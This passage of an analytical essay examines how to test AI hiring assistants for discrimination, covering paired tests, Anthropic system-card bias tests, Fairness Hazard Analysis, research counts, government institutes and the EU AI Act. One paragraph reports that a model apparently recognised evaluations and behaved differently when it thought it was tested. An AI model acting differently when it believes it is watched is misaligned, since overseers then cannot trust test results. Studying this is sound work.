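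The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give a valid answer.

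A company that rents a commercial model usually can't make such an edit, because it has no access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks made the edit only on the four open models. Their prompts also typically lacked a detailed job description, and developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the study.

A paired test of the depot company's assistant would probably find its preference for certain names, and the edit might remove that preference. Neither would deal with the penalty for gaps in employment. Both copies of a CV contain the same gap, so the assistant marks both down and the test shows no difference. The test would also miss the recruiters' habits and the lack of appeals, since it involves no recruiters or applicants.

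A paired test also cannot show whether the assistant recommends people who can do the job, so an employer needs to measure accuracy as well as bias. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) measured both when it compared several language models with a specialised hiring model.

### What a model's developer tests before release

The depot company might assume that the developer of the underlying language model has already tested it for discrimination. Developers publish such tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) groups its bias tests with tests on child safety and self-harm in a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness", which suggests that Anthropic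 treats bias as part of safety.

The bias tests cover political even-handedness, stereotypes and elections. For even-handedness, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing political positions, and another Claude model grades whether the replies are equally thorough. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The pairs do not vary race or sex. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the lens through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias.

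Only BBQ, the stereotype test whose two sets of questions Ren and colleagues examined, deals mainly with protected traits. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. In one version the correct answer is "unknown", and in the other an extra sentence shows that the 22-year-old was forgetful.

On the questions without enough information, Mythos 5.1 scored 100% and Mythos 5 had scored 99.9%, so these questions can no longer show much improvement. On the questions with enough information, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 89.9%, but Ren and colleagues' complaint applies here because those questions largely test reading. Anthropic also reports a bias score of −0.91% for them. The minus sign means the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

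The model doesn't choose whom to interview in any of these tests. Given Karvonen and Marks's results, the depot company shouldn't take a near-perfect score on short questions as evidence about its own assistant.

The bias section also sets no score that would stop a release. Anthropic keeps its formal thresholds for catastrophic risks, which the card covers in a separate chapter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to two of these thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. This division between measuring bias and setting thresholds for catastrophe resembles the narrow view in practice, and Silva and Oduro found it in most developers' safety frameworks.

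Anthropic could still hold back a model with terrible bias scores, but its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggests how it handles weaker results in this chapter. Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing its own chatbot's instructions, and left the rest for future training. A similar fix for bias would not automatically reach the depot company, because a business that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions.

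The card for the next version, Fable and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also includes the chapter. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists "Safeguards and Harmlessness" in the same position, after the chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks.

### Borrowing methods from safety engineering

Testing the model alone could not show that recruiters had stopped reading CVs. Safety engineers have methods for examining a whole process, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) explored whether AI companies could use them for social harms. The researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their reactions to two of these methods.

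Failure Mode and Effects Analysis has helped engineers assess nuclear power plants and the space shuttle. The analyst lists what each part of a system should do and how it could go wrong. She scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. System Theoretic Process Analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid. The analyst maps who controls what and looks for actions that could lead to those losses, even if no part has failed.

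An analyst using the failure method would ask how the hiring assistant could go wrong when reading CVs. An analyst using the system method would also ask what happens when a recruiter follows a recommendation without checking it. The failure method therefore suits the malfunction view, and the system method the wide-safety view.

The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed thought both methods could give their work a useful structure, but saw serious difficulties in fitting them into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, since the interviewees had not yet tried the methods on their own systems.

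### Fairness Hazard Analysis

A more recent method is designed specifically for fairness. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt a check that safety engineers make early in a project, before they have a detailed design. The depot company could apply it to its hiring process in four steps:

1. **Describe the process.** The analysts interview the people who run it and draw a diagram of every activity, decision and person involved, from the job advert to the final offer.
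2. **Identify the hazards.** They go through the diagram and ask how each step could lead to unfair treatment. One hazard is that recruiters never see the CVs that the assistant rejects.
3. **Assess each hazard.** They work out which later decision it would affect first, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. **Plan a mitigation.** They propose a change for each hazard. For example, a recruiter could read a random sample of the rejected CVs every week.

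The impact scale runs from "none", for a difference in treatment that is intended and justified, to "critical", for structural unfairness that may break the law. The likelihood scale runs from "rare" to "systemic", which means that the hazard is built into the process and will recur until somebody changes it. Together, the two ratings give a level of risk:

| Likelihood | No impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
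|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

The assistant's penalty for gaps in employment is systemic, because it affects every applicant with a gap. If the analysts rate its impact as high, the risk is critical. If the company persuades them that gaps matter for running a depot, they will rate the impact as "none", which makes the risk "none" too. Nobody then has to change anything, although the analysts must record their reasoning. The dispute about whether the penalty is fair therefore becomes a dispute about how to rate its impact.

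### Two real hiring processes

Broccia and colleagues tried the method on two employers, a manufacturer of industrial machinery with about 2,000 staff and a school at a Swiss university with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its hiring process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. These hazards are potential problems, and the percentages don't measure how many applicants were harmed.

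Most of the hazards had nothing to do with AI. At the manufacturer, managers might appoint an internal candidate without comparing them with anyone else, or judge CVs differently when tired. At the school, senior members might dominate a selection committee. Not all of the AI hazards came from the model's biases. The school used AI to generate interview questions, so an applicant who had practised with the same language model might find the questions familiar.

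Two analysts examined each diagram separately and then compared their findings. Both found 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14, and each remaining hazard was found by only one of them. Biologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population. The same calculation suggests about 17 hazards at each employer, so the analysts may have missed two or three at each. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. The analysts were not applying for jobs there, and some hazards may be obvious only to applicants.

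The employers' staff corrected some of the results. At the school, they rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the hiring process, because one of them already oversaw it. They also pointed out that some appointments happened informally and were not on the diagram. The manufacturer's representative agreed that the layout of a CV could unfairly influence a reader, and called the hazard "super realistic". But she refused to make applicants fill in a standard form, which she thought suited very large companies and was too impersonal for hers.

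Broccia and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not consult job applicants, they have not checked whether different analysts would give the same ratings, and nobody has tried the proposed changes to see whether hiring becomes fairer. People who helped develop the method also did the analysis, so they had some reason to find it useful.

At the depot company, analysts using the method would probably identify the recruiters' reliance on the assistant. Broccia and colleagues found the same hazard in an invented example with an AI tool that ranked applicants. The analysts might also identify the penalty for gaps and the lack of appeals. They could list a preference for certain names as a possibility, but they would need a paired test to find out whether the assistant has one.

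### Starting with the people affected

People who hold the injustice view have no single established test. They are more likely to examine a system already in use, ask the people it affects, and question whether anyone should be using it. Rismani and colleagues describe related approaches, such as participatory design, in which people who are usually left out help to design a system. These approaches don't explicitly assess risk, but they can help a tester know which harms to look for.

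The studies of COMPAS and the health algorithm were audits of systems in use, and relied on records of real defendants and patients. Outsiders can also run experiments on a live service. Ramadan and colleagues mention AdFisher, a tool that monitors how the advertisements people see online change with their browsing and privacy settings. It works much like Themis, but an auditor can use it without the advertising company's help.

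An auditor of the depot company would compare the interview rates of male and female applicants. These rates reflect everything that happened to the applicants, so the comparison could reveal the effects of the penalty for gaps even if nobody had suspected one. But it is much less sensitive than a paired test. With 200 men and 200 women and an overall interview rate of 40%, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 10 percentage points. The audit would easily detect the old tool's 20-point difference but could miss a 3-point preference for certain names.

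The auditor would then talk to the applicants, who would know about the one-line email. Some would probably have tried to appeal. Others might say they hid a gap in employment, or that a friend saw the advert and didn't bother to apply. Testing the software could not reveal this, and Broccia and colleagues' interviews with managers probably could not have either. Raji and Dobbe would go further and let affected people help set the requirements.

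Consulting applicants is difficult because their interests differ. A woman without a gap in employment, for example, may be happy with an assistant that marks gaps down. The auditor has to decide whom to ask and what to do when applicants disagree. Applicants also can't easily notice a preference for certain names, because each sees only one decision.

### Whether to use the assistant at all

Selbst and colleagues would ask why the company needs an assistant, and so would Narayanan. They would have some reason to ask in the original case, where all 400 applicants for the depot jobs were equally qualified and so could not be ranked by ability. A lottery would have passed about 80 men and 80 women, cost almost nothing, and been easy to explain to the rejected applicants.

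The company could not have known that the applicants were equally qualified, but it could check whether the people its assistant recommends become better managers than the people it rejects, perhaps by hiring a few from each group. If they don't, the assistant is not worth using, even if it does well on fairness tests.

A paired test cannot show that an employer should stop using AI for a task, because it measures only whether the assistant treats similar people alike. Fairness Hazard Analysis could in principle lead to that conclusion, since its analysts may change any part of the process. But in the two case studies, Broccia and colleagues never proposed this and instead suggested human reviewers and second AI models.

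Rejecting the assistant would not necessarily help the women, because the company would presumably return the decisions to its managers. Anyone who argues against the assistant therefore has to say whether the managers or a lottery should replace it.

### When to stop and what counts as a pass

The three approaches also differ in when a tester can stop, who decides what counts as a pass, and how an employer could pass without treating anybody better:

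| Approach | When the tester can stop | Who sets the threshold | How to pass without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | When the margin of error is small enough | Usually the employer or supplier, unless a law does | Adjust the assistant to the names and prompts in the test |
| Fairness Hazard Analysis | When the analysts have examined every step in the diagram | The analysts, after discussion with staff | Leave a step out, or rate its impact as "none" |
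| Justice-led testing | No fixed point | Ideally the people affected, but often whoever pays | Consult people who are likely to approve, or ignore the answers |

Paired tests have the clearest stopping rule, but it applies only to the prompts the tester has tried. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's description or a demand for the top 10% could change the result completely. The depot company would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it rewrote its instructions or changed models. A hazard analysis also goes out of date, but usually more slowly, because it depends less on the exact wording of a prompt.

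A language model might also pass a test because it can tell that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. The model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to act differently as a result in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how the model's behaviour changed. The audit was not about hiring, but a CV with a stereotypical name and a warning about discrimination looks a lot like a test. Models recognising the test might help to explain why the bias came back when realistic details were added, although Karvonen and Marks did not investigate this.

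An outside auditor is harder to fool because she studies what happened to real applicants, and the employer can't improve those results just by adjusting the assistant to a known test. She can also choose her own threshold, but she usually can't make the employer accept it. Her evidence arrives only after people have lost interviews.

The depot company can afford all three approaches, since a paired test costs little and the company's hiring process is not very complicated. It should probably start by testing whether the assistant chooses better managers than a lottery would. If the assistant doesn't, the company can skip the other tests.

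## What the label does to research and to company and government agendas

The depot company can pay for its own tests, but it depends on researchers to invent them, on developers to decide what to check before they release a model, and on governments to fund institutes that examine the most capable models. Critics of the narrow view say the word "safety" draws the attention of all three groups away from discrimination.

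The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* describes how this could happen. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, wrote it shortly before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, while the government was recruiting technical experts on frontier AI. They argued that a narrow idea of safety determines whom a government hires, and that those people determine which harms anyone looks for. In their example, engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and the resulting cars killed women at much higher rates. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers have since tried to measure parts of it.

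### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro made the most detailed attempt. They collected the titles and abstracts of papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics and society. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290 papers.

A language model sorted each paper by its main focus into ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It then reread the ethics and safety candidates and discarded those that raised the subject only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For these, it recorded the methods, evidence and any treatment of race.

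Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers), when it overtook ethics research, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Six of the eight mentioned race only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presented a method for interpreting image generators that could also help to analyse bias, and the other drew on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of future AI.

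Across both fields, Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that dealt with race as a substantial topic. Only 3 described the racial harm in terms of safety. Several papers found that safety measures, either toxicity filters or the training meant to make models behave well, disadvantaged racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Even these papers presented their findings as ethics rather than safety.

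The two fields also use different methods and evidence:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro consider this gap important because evidence of harm to Black people often comes from studying people and institutions. The study of the health algorithm, for example, needed a hospital's records of real patients. Among the 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% drew on participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits. These figures are far higher than those for safety, but at least 46% of the 77 papers used none of the three.

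Safety researchers published little about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest were about interpreting models, attacking them or training them to behave. So the label was not simply moving researchers at these conferences from studying racism to studying bioweapons.

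### What the count leaves open

Some of these results follow from the definitions. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in the leading developers' frameworks. Under their rules, a study of social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. A typical paper on racist chatbots was therefore very unlikely to appear among the 2,182.

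They acknowledge this, and say they rest their argument on three other measures: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where they publish. The first still depends on the definitions, because the classifier had already moved most papers about racial bias elsewhere. The vocabulary is also weaker evidence than it looks, because typical ethics words include "bias" and "fairness", and somebody who measures racial bias will naturally write "bias". The place of publication is the most independent measure. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those about race, though researchers founded those conferences partly to publish such work.

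A wider definition of safety would have changed Silva and Oduro's results. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified many of the same papers but counted robustness as part of safety. Silva and Oduro's classifier matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels.

The analysis also covers only titles and abstracts, so a paper that reports tests for racial differences only in its main text counts as not mentioning race. It excludes journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so it misses the stereotype scores in Anthropic's system cards and most companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. But the classification is reasonably reliable. When a second language model disagreed with the first, one of the researchers checked the 131 disputed labels and sided with the first model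 on 73% of them.

The biggest limit of a count is that it can't show what caused the neglect. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, when it should have fallen if safety had crowded out that research. The increase was fourfold, while the conferences as a whole grew about threefold, so the share of all papers that focused on race rose from roughly 0.24% to 0.34%. The proportion of ethics papers published at ethics conferences also fell, from 40% in the first three years to 32% in the last three.

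The figures support a milder complaint, that research on race gained almost nothing from the expansion of safety research. Safety research produced about 1,250 more papers in 2025 than in 2020. People who hoped the new interest in protecting people from AI would extend to discrimination have good reason to be disappointed.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro offer a more ambitious explanation, drawn from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. Silva and Oduro think the usual definition of AI safety does the same. By their account, it leads people to call suffering a "catastrophe" or "bias" according to who suffers, with little regard to how severe the suffering is.

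Silva and Oduro quote two well-known figures who put existential risk ahead of other concerns. In 2023 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once everybody is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton said he considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the movement's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics.

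Tegmark and Hinton could reply that extinction would kill every Black person along with everyone else, so if extinction is at all likely, its severity alone could explain why they put it first. The movement's ancestry doesn't affect how likely extinction is. Silva and Oduro's argument works better against definitions of safety that already include lesser harms, because anyone who uses them needs a reason other than severity to leave discrimination out.

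Silva and Oduro warn against reading their results as an argument for absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms. They don't treat AI ethics as a model either, because they think much of it has been ineffective.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 published at twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields.

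Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers were through co-authorship links. A person is one step from her co-authors, two steps from their co-authors, and so on. Of all possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

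Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but their other figures suggest something smaller. Two ethics researchers were within five steps of each other only 15.0% of the time, so they were less closely connected to each other than to people in safety. At seven steps, the difference between pairs from the same field and pairs from different fields was no longer statistically significant. And of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. (That figure is probably too high. The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", so an ordinary fairness paper could count as partly about safety.)

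They also warn that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist even if the two fields mixed freely.

Roytburg and Miller suggest two reasons for the split. Ethics researchers complain that work on existential risk diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. Both complaints are common, but co-authorship data can't show whether they cause the split, since researchers may simply work with others who share their methods. Neither this study nor Silva and Oduro's measured funding, though much of the quarrel is about it.

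### How bias left the International AI Safety Report

Roytburg and Miller say that the same split has spread to policy, and cite the first International AI Safety Report as largely neglecting bias and fairness. That description was unfair to the first edition, but would have fit the second well.

Governments commissioned these reports after the 2023 summit as a shared account of the science. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a chapter on bias in the part on malfunctions, between the chapters on reliability and loss of control. The chapter covered race and sex, as well as age and disability, which researchers had studied much less. At one leading conference in 2023, studies were twice as likely to address race and gender as to address age. The report classed biased outputs as an established harm, along with scams, intimate images made without consent, unreliable answers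 and privacy violations.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the chapter. Their part on malfunctions covers only reliability and loss of control. They state in a footnote that the scope is narrower than in 2025 and omits subjects including bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, explains in the foreword that they decided after extensive consultation to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is so uncertain that careful analysis can be especially valuable. He adds that a narrower report will complement other efforts, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

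This is a reasonable argument for dividing up the work, but it doesn't fully explain the choice of chapters. Bengio and colleagues kept the effects of AI on jobs, as well as scams and fake intimate images, which were as well established as bias in 2025. The first edition had also described newly discovered forms of bias, such as models responding differently to people who write in a particular dialect, so bias was partly an emerging subject too. Whether readers have lost anything depends on how thoroughly the UN panel covers bias.

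### Company frameworks

A definition matters more in practice when a company attaches rules to it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies for their most advanced models. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The policies rely heavily on "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, then the company must add safeguards.

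Bengio and colleagues compared twelve such frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and only NVIDIA's and Cohere's listed discrimination as a covered risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. A risk that companies chose to leave out may therefore be missing from their legal duties too.

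NVIDIA's exception is weaker than it appears. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards of frontier models, and such models need approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. But a model goes to the committee because its capabilities are broad and undefined, or because it acts without asking its users, whether or not anyone has found it discriminating. The company also said it was not developing any frontier models at the time.

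The company's way of scoring hazards is a further problem for discrimination:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores from 1 to 4 and each of the other items from 0.5 to 2, so the total runs from 1 to 64. A hazard that is very likely (4), permanent (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1) scores 32 if it appears instantly, because speed of onset then counts for 2. If the same hazard builds up gradually, as discrimination usually does, speed counts for only 0.5 and the score falls to 20. The formula has no separate term for how many people are harmed or how badly.

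Cohere takes discrimination more seriously. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) imagines a model that summarises résumés for hiring managers, and rates both the likelihood and severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It rates malware as more severe but unlikely among its business customers. Its list of possible harms even includes a model refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

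Cohere most likely treats discrimination as a safety issue because of its customers. It sells to businesses, which it notes may have a legal duty not to discriminate. When it published the framework, Cohere said it was concentrating on its customers' practical problems rather than speculative risks. A few months later, it listed fairness first among seven themes in AI safety. So a company can easily count discrimination as a safety issue if its customers are worried about being sued.

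### The British and American institutes

The UK government originally gave its AI Safety Institute a wide remit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak promised the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The government repeated the promise a week later in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT (2025), called this a "reset". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), the department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute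 said he was "deeply concerned".

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, similarly said that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). But The Independent also noted that the institute's existing remit covered the wider effects of AI on society. If Hogarth was right, the institute had never done much about bias, and the new name changed little. Comparing how many of its staff worked on bias before and after the renaming would test this.

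In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute's new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Silva and Oduro's complaint is much more convincing here than it was against Tegmark and Hinton. A typical fraud is less severe than being refused medical care, so severity can't explain why the list includes fraud but not discrimination. Kyle could answer that a security institute should deal with criminals, and that most biased software isn't the work of criminals. That boundary is coherent, but it depends on whether someone intended the harm rather than on how severe the harm is.

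The United States went further. Its own AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to the institute's research partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

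Bias therefore stayed on the American agenda, but the bias that worried the administration was left-wing opinion in models' answers rather than the rejection of Black applicants.

### Label, politics or division of labour

The UK's institute is only weak evidence that the word "safety" decides what institutions work on. It lost its remit on bias on the same day as its old name, but Kyle chose both, so the new name is at least as likely to be an effect of the change in remit as its cause. The International AI Safety Report lost its chapter on bias without changing its name.

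Politics explains the governments' behaviour better. In Washington, officials removed "safety" and "fairness" from the same instructions, which would make little sense if the two labels were competing for attention. In London, the department mentioned bias alongside freedom of speech, as though both were political disputes that a security institute should avoid. Kyle also said that he wanted to "unleash AI and grow the economy". A government with these priorities would probably have dropped bias from the institute's remit whatever label bias carried. The politics may also have spread beyond the institutes. The UK institute provided the secretariat for the second International AI Safety Report, although the writing team had full discretion over its contents.

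In universities, much of the pattern looks like an ordinary division of labour. People who study discrimination had their own conferences and methods before safety research became popular, and their share of the research held steady while safety grew. This works as long as each group learns what it needs from the other, but the research on toxicity filters suggests that they sometimes don't. Safety researchers build these filters, yet some of the evidence against the filters appears at conferences that publish only 3% of safety papers.

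The label matters most in company frameworks, because there it determines which rules apply. A company that finds its model can help with a cyberattack may have promised to delay the release. If it finds that the model gives Black applicants lower scores, most frameworks require nothing, and whether anybody acts depends on which people are involved in the decision. Companies could change this without settling what "safety" means, for instance by promising not to release a filter until they have tested it on the main dialects its users write in.

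## Who is held responsible under each view

A company whose safety framework contains no promises about discrimination still has to obey the law. Safety regulators impose duties on makers before anybody is hurt. Courts that apply discrimination law mostly wait for a complaint, then examine what the employer did and why. Organisations that adopt ethics codes set their own obligations. The choice between these models determines whether the burden of proof falls on the women whom the depot company turned away or on somebody else.

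### Who must prove what

Under safety regulation, the maker has to show that it looked for hazards and reduced them. A regulator who finds that a ladder collapses doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer meant it to. If such a law covered the depot tool, the supplier would have to produce its test records before any woman applied, whatever its intentions.

A rejected applicant can bring two kinds of claim under US discrimination law. In a disparate-treatment claim, she has to prove that the employer intended to treat her differently because of a protected trait. In a disparate-impact claim, she has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disadvantage for her group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, she can win by identifying an equally effective but less discriminatory practice that it refused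 to adopt. The depot case would therefore depend largely on whether the company could prove that people with gaps in employment make worse managers.

In the EU, a job applicant who alleges discrimination must establish facts from which a court may presume it, and the employer must then disprove it. Those facts can be hard to find. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software engineer of Russian origin, without interviewing her. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired instead, but that judges could take the company's refusal to tell her into account.

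An ethics code normally requires no proof from anyone. A false public promise may count as deception under consumer law, but a company can avoid that risk by promising very little.

| Model | When it applies | Who must prove what | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Before sale and during use | The maker must show that it found and reduced the risks | No |
| US law on disparate treatment | After a complaint | The applicant must prove a discriminatory motive | Yes |
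| US law on disparate impact | After a complaint | The applicant must prove that a practice burdens her group, and the employer must then justify it | No |
| Ethics code | When the organisation chooses | Nobody has to prove anything | Only if the code mentions it |

The malfunction view and the wide-safety view both fit safety regulation fairly well. People who hold the injustice view will probably prefer discrimination law, because it gives the wronged person her own legal claim. The narrow view is compatible with any legal model that avoids the word "safety". But the views match the legal models only loosely, because disparate impact law, like safety regulation, doesn't require bad intent, and legislators have also tried to use safety regulation to protect people from discrimination.

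### A product-safety law that protects rights

The largest such attempt is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its structure comes from European laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, under which makers assess their own products, keep technical files and answer to market inspectors. But the Act aims to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications.

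The depot tool's supplier would have most of the duties. It would have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would also have to use sufficiently representative data and examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An obvious place to start would be the ten years of decisions by managers who avoided people with gaps in employment. The depot company, as the user, would have to assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it was using the tool.

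After a sale, the supplier must report any "serious incident" to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

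The third of these covers unlawful discrimination, while the other three would be familiar to any safety engineer. Under this definition, it is a serious incident when a hiring tool illegally rejects women, even if nobody is hurt and the software worked as designed. European law is therefore close to the wide-safety view.

Suppliers may report few cases under this duty, however. A supplier can easily recognise a death, but to report discrimination it would have to conclude that its own product had probably led to a breach of the law. A rule that burdens women may also be lawful if the employer can justify it, and the supplier may never have heard the justification.

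### Delays and a poor fit

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year (Euronews, 2025). According to Cooley, a law firm, the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most hiring tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products. The delay came partly because companies still lacked the technical standards for putting the legal requirements into practice.

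The amendments also ease the conflict between testing for bias and protecting sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Suppliers may therefore find it easier to check for discrimination well before the law requires them to.

Some legal scholars think the Act's whole approach suits rights badly. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, for instance, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights creates difficulties for both. One difficulty is acceptable remaining risk. A lift inspector can accept a very small chance of an accident, but it sounds odd to tell a woman rejected by a hiring tool that its discrimination was within the permitted range. Another is that most suppliers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, check their own compliance without an outside assessor. They will generally use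 standards written by technical committees, whose members know more about testing than about equality law.

These objections show that a product inspector shouldn't have the final word on what counts as discrimination, but not that the Act's duties are useless. A woman who sues under discrimination law needs evidence of how the tool treats other women, and the Act would require the supplier to have looked for that evidence. The delay is weak evidence that rights are hard to standardise, since it applies equally to the health and safety requirements.

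### What developers of general-purpose models have promised

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the depot company's hiring assistant. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The final version requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have to assess discrimination only if they decide it is serious enough. The code's incident-reporting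 rules do cover breaches of fundamental-rights law.

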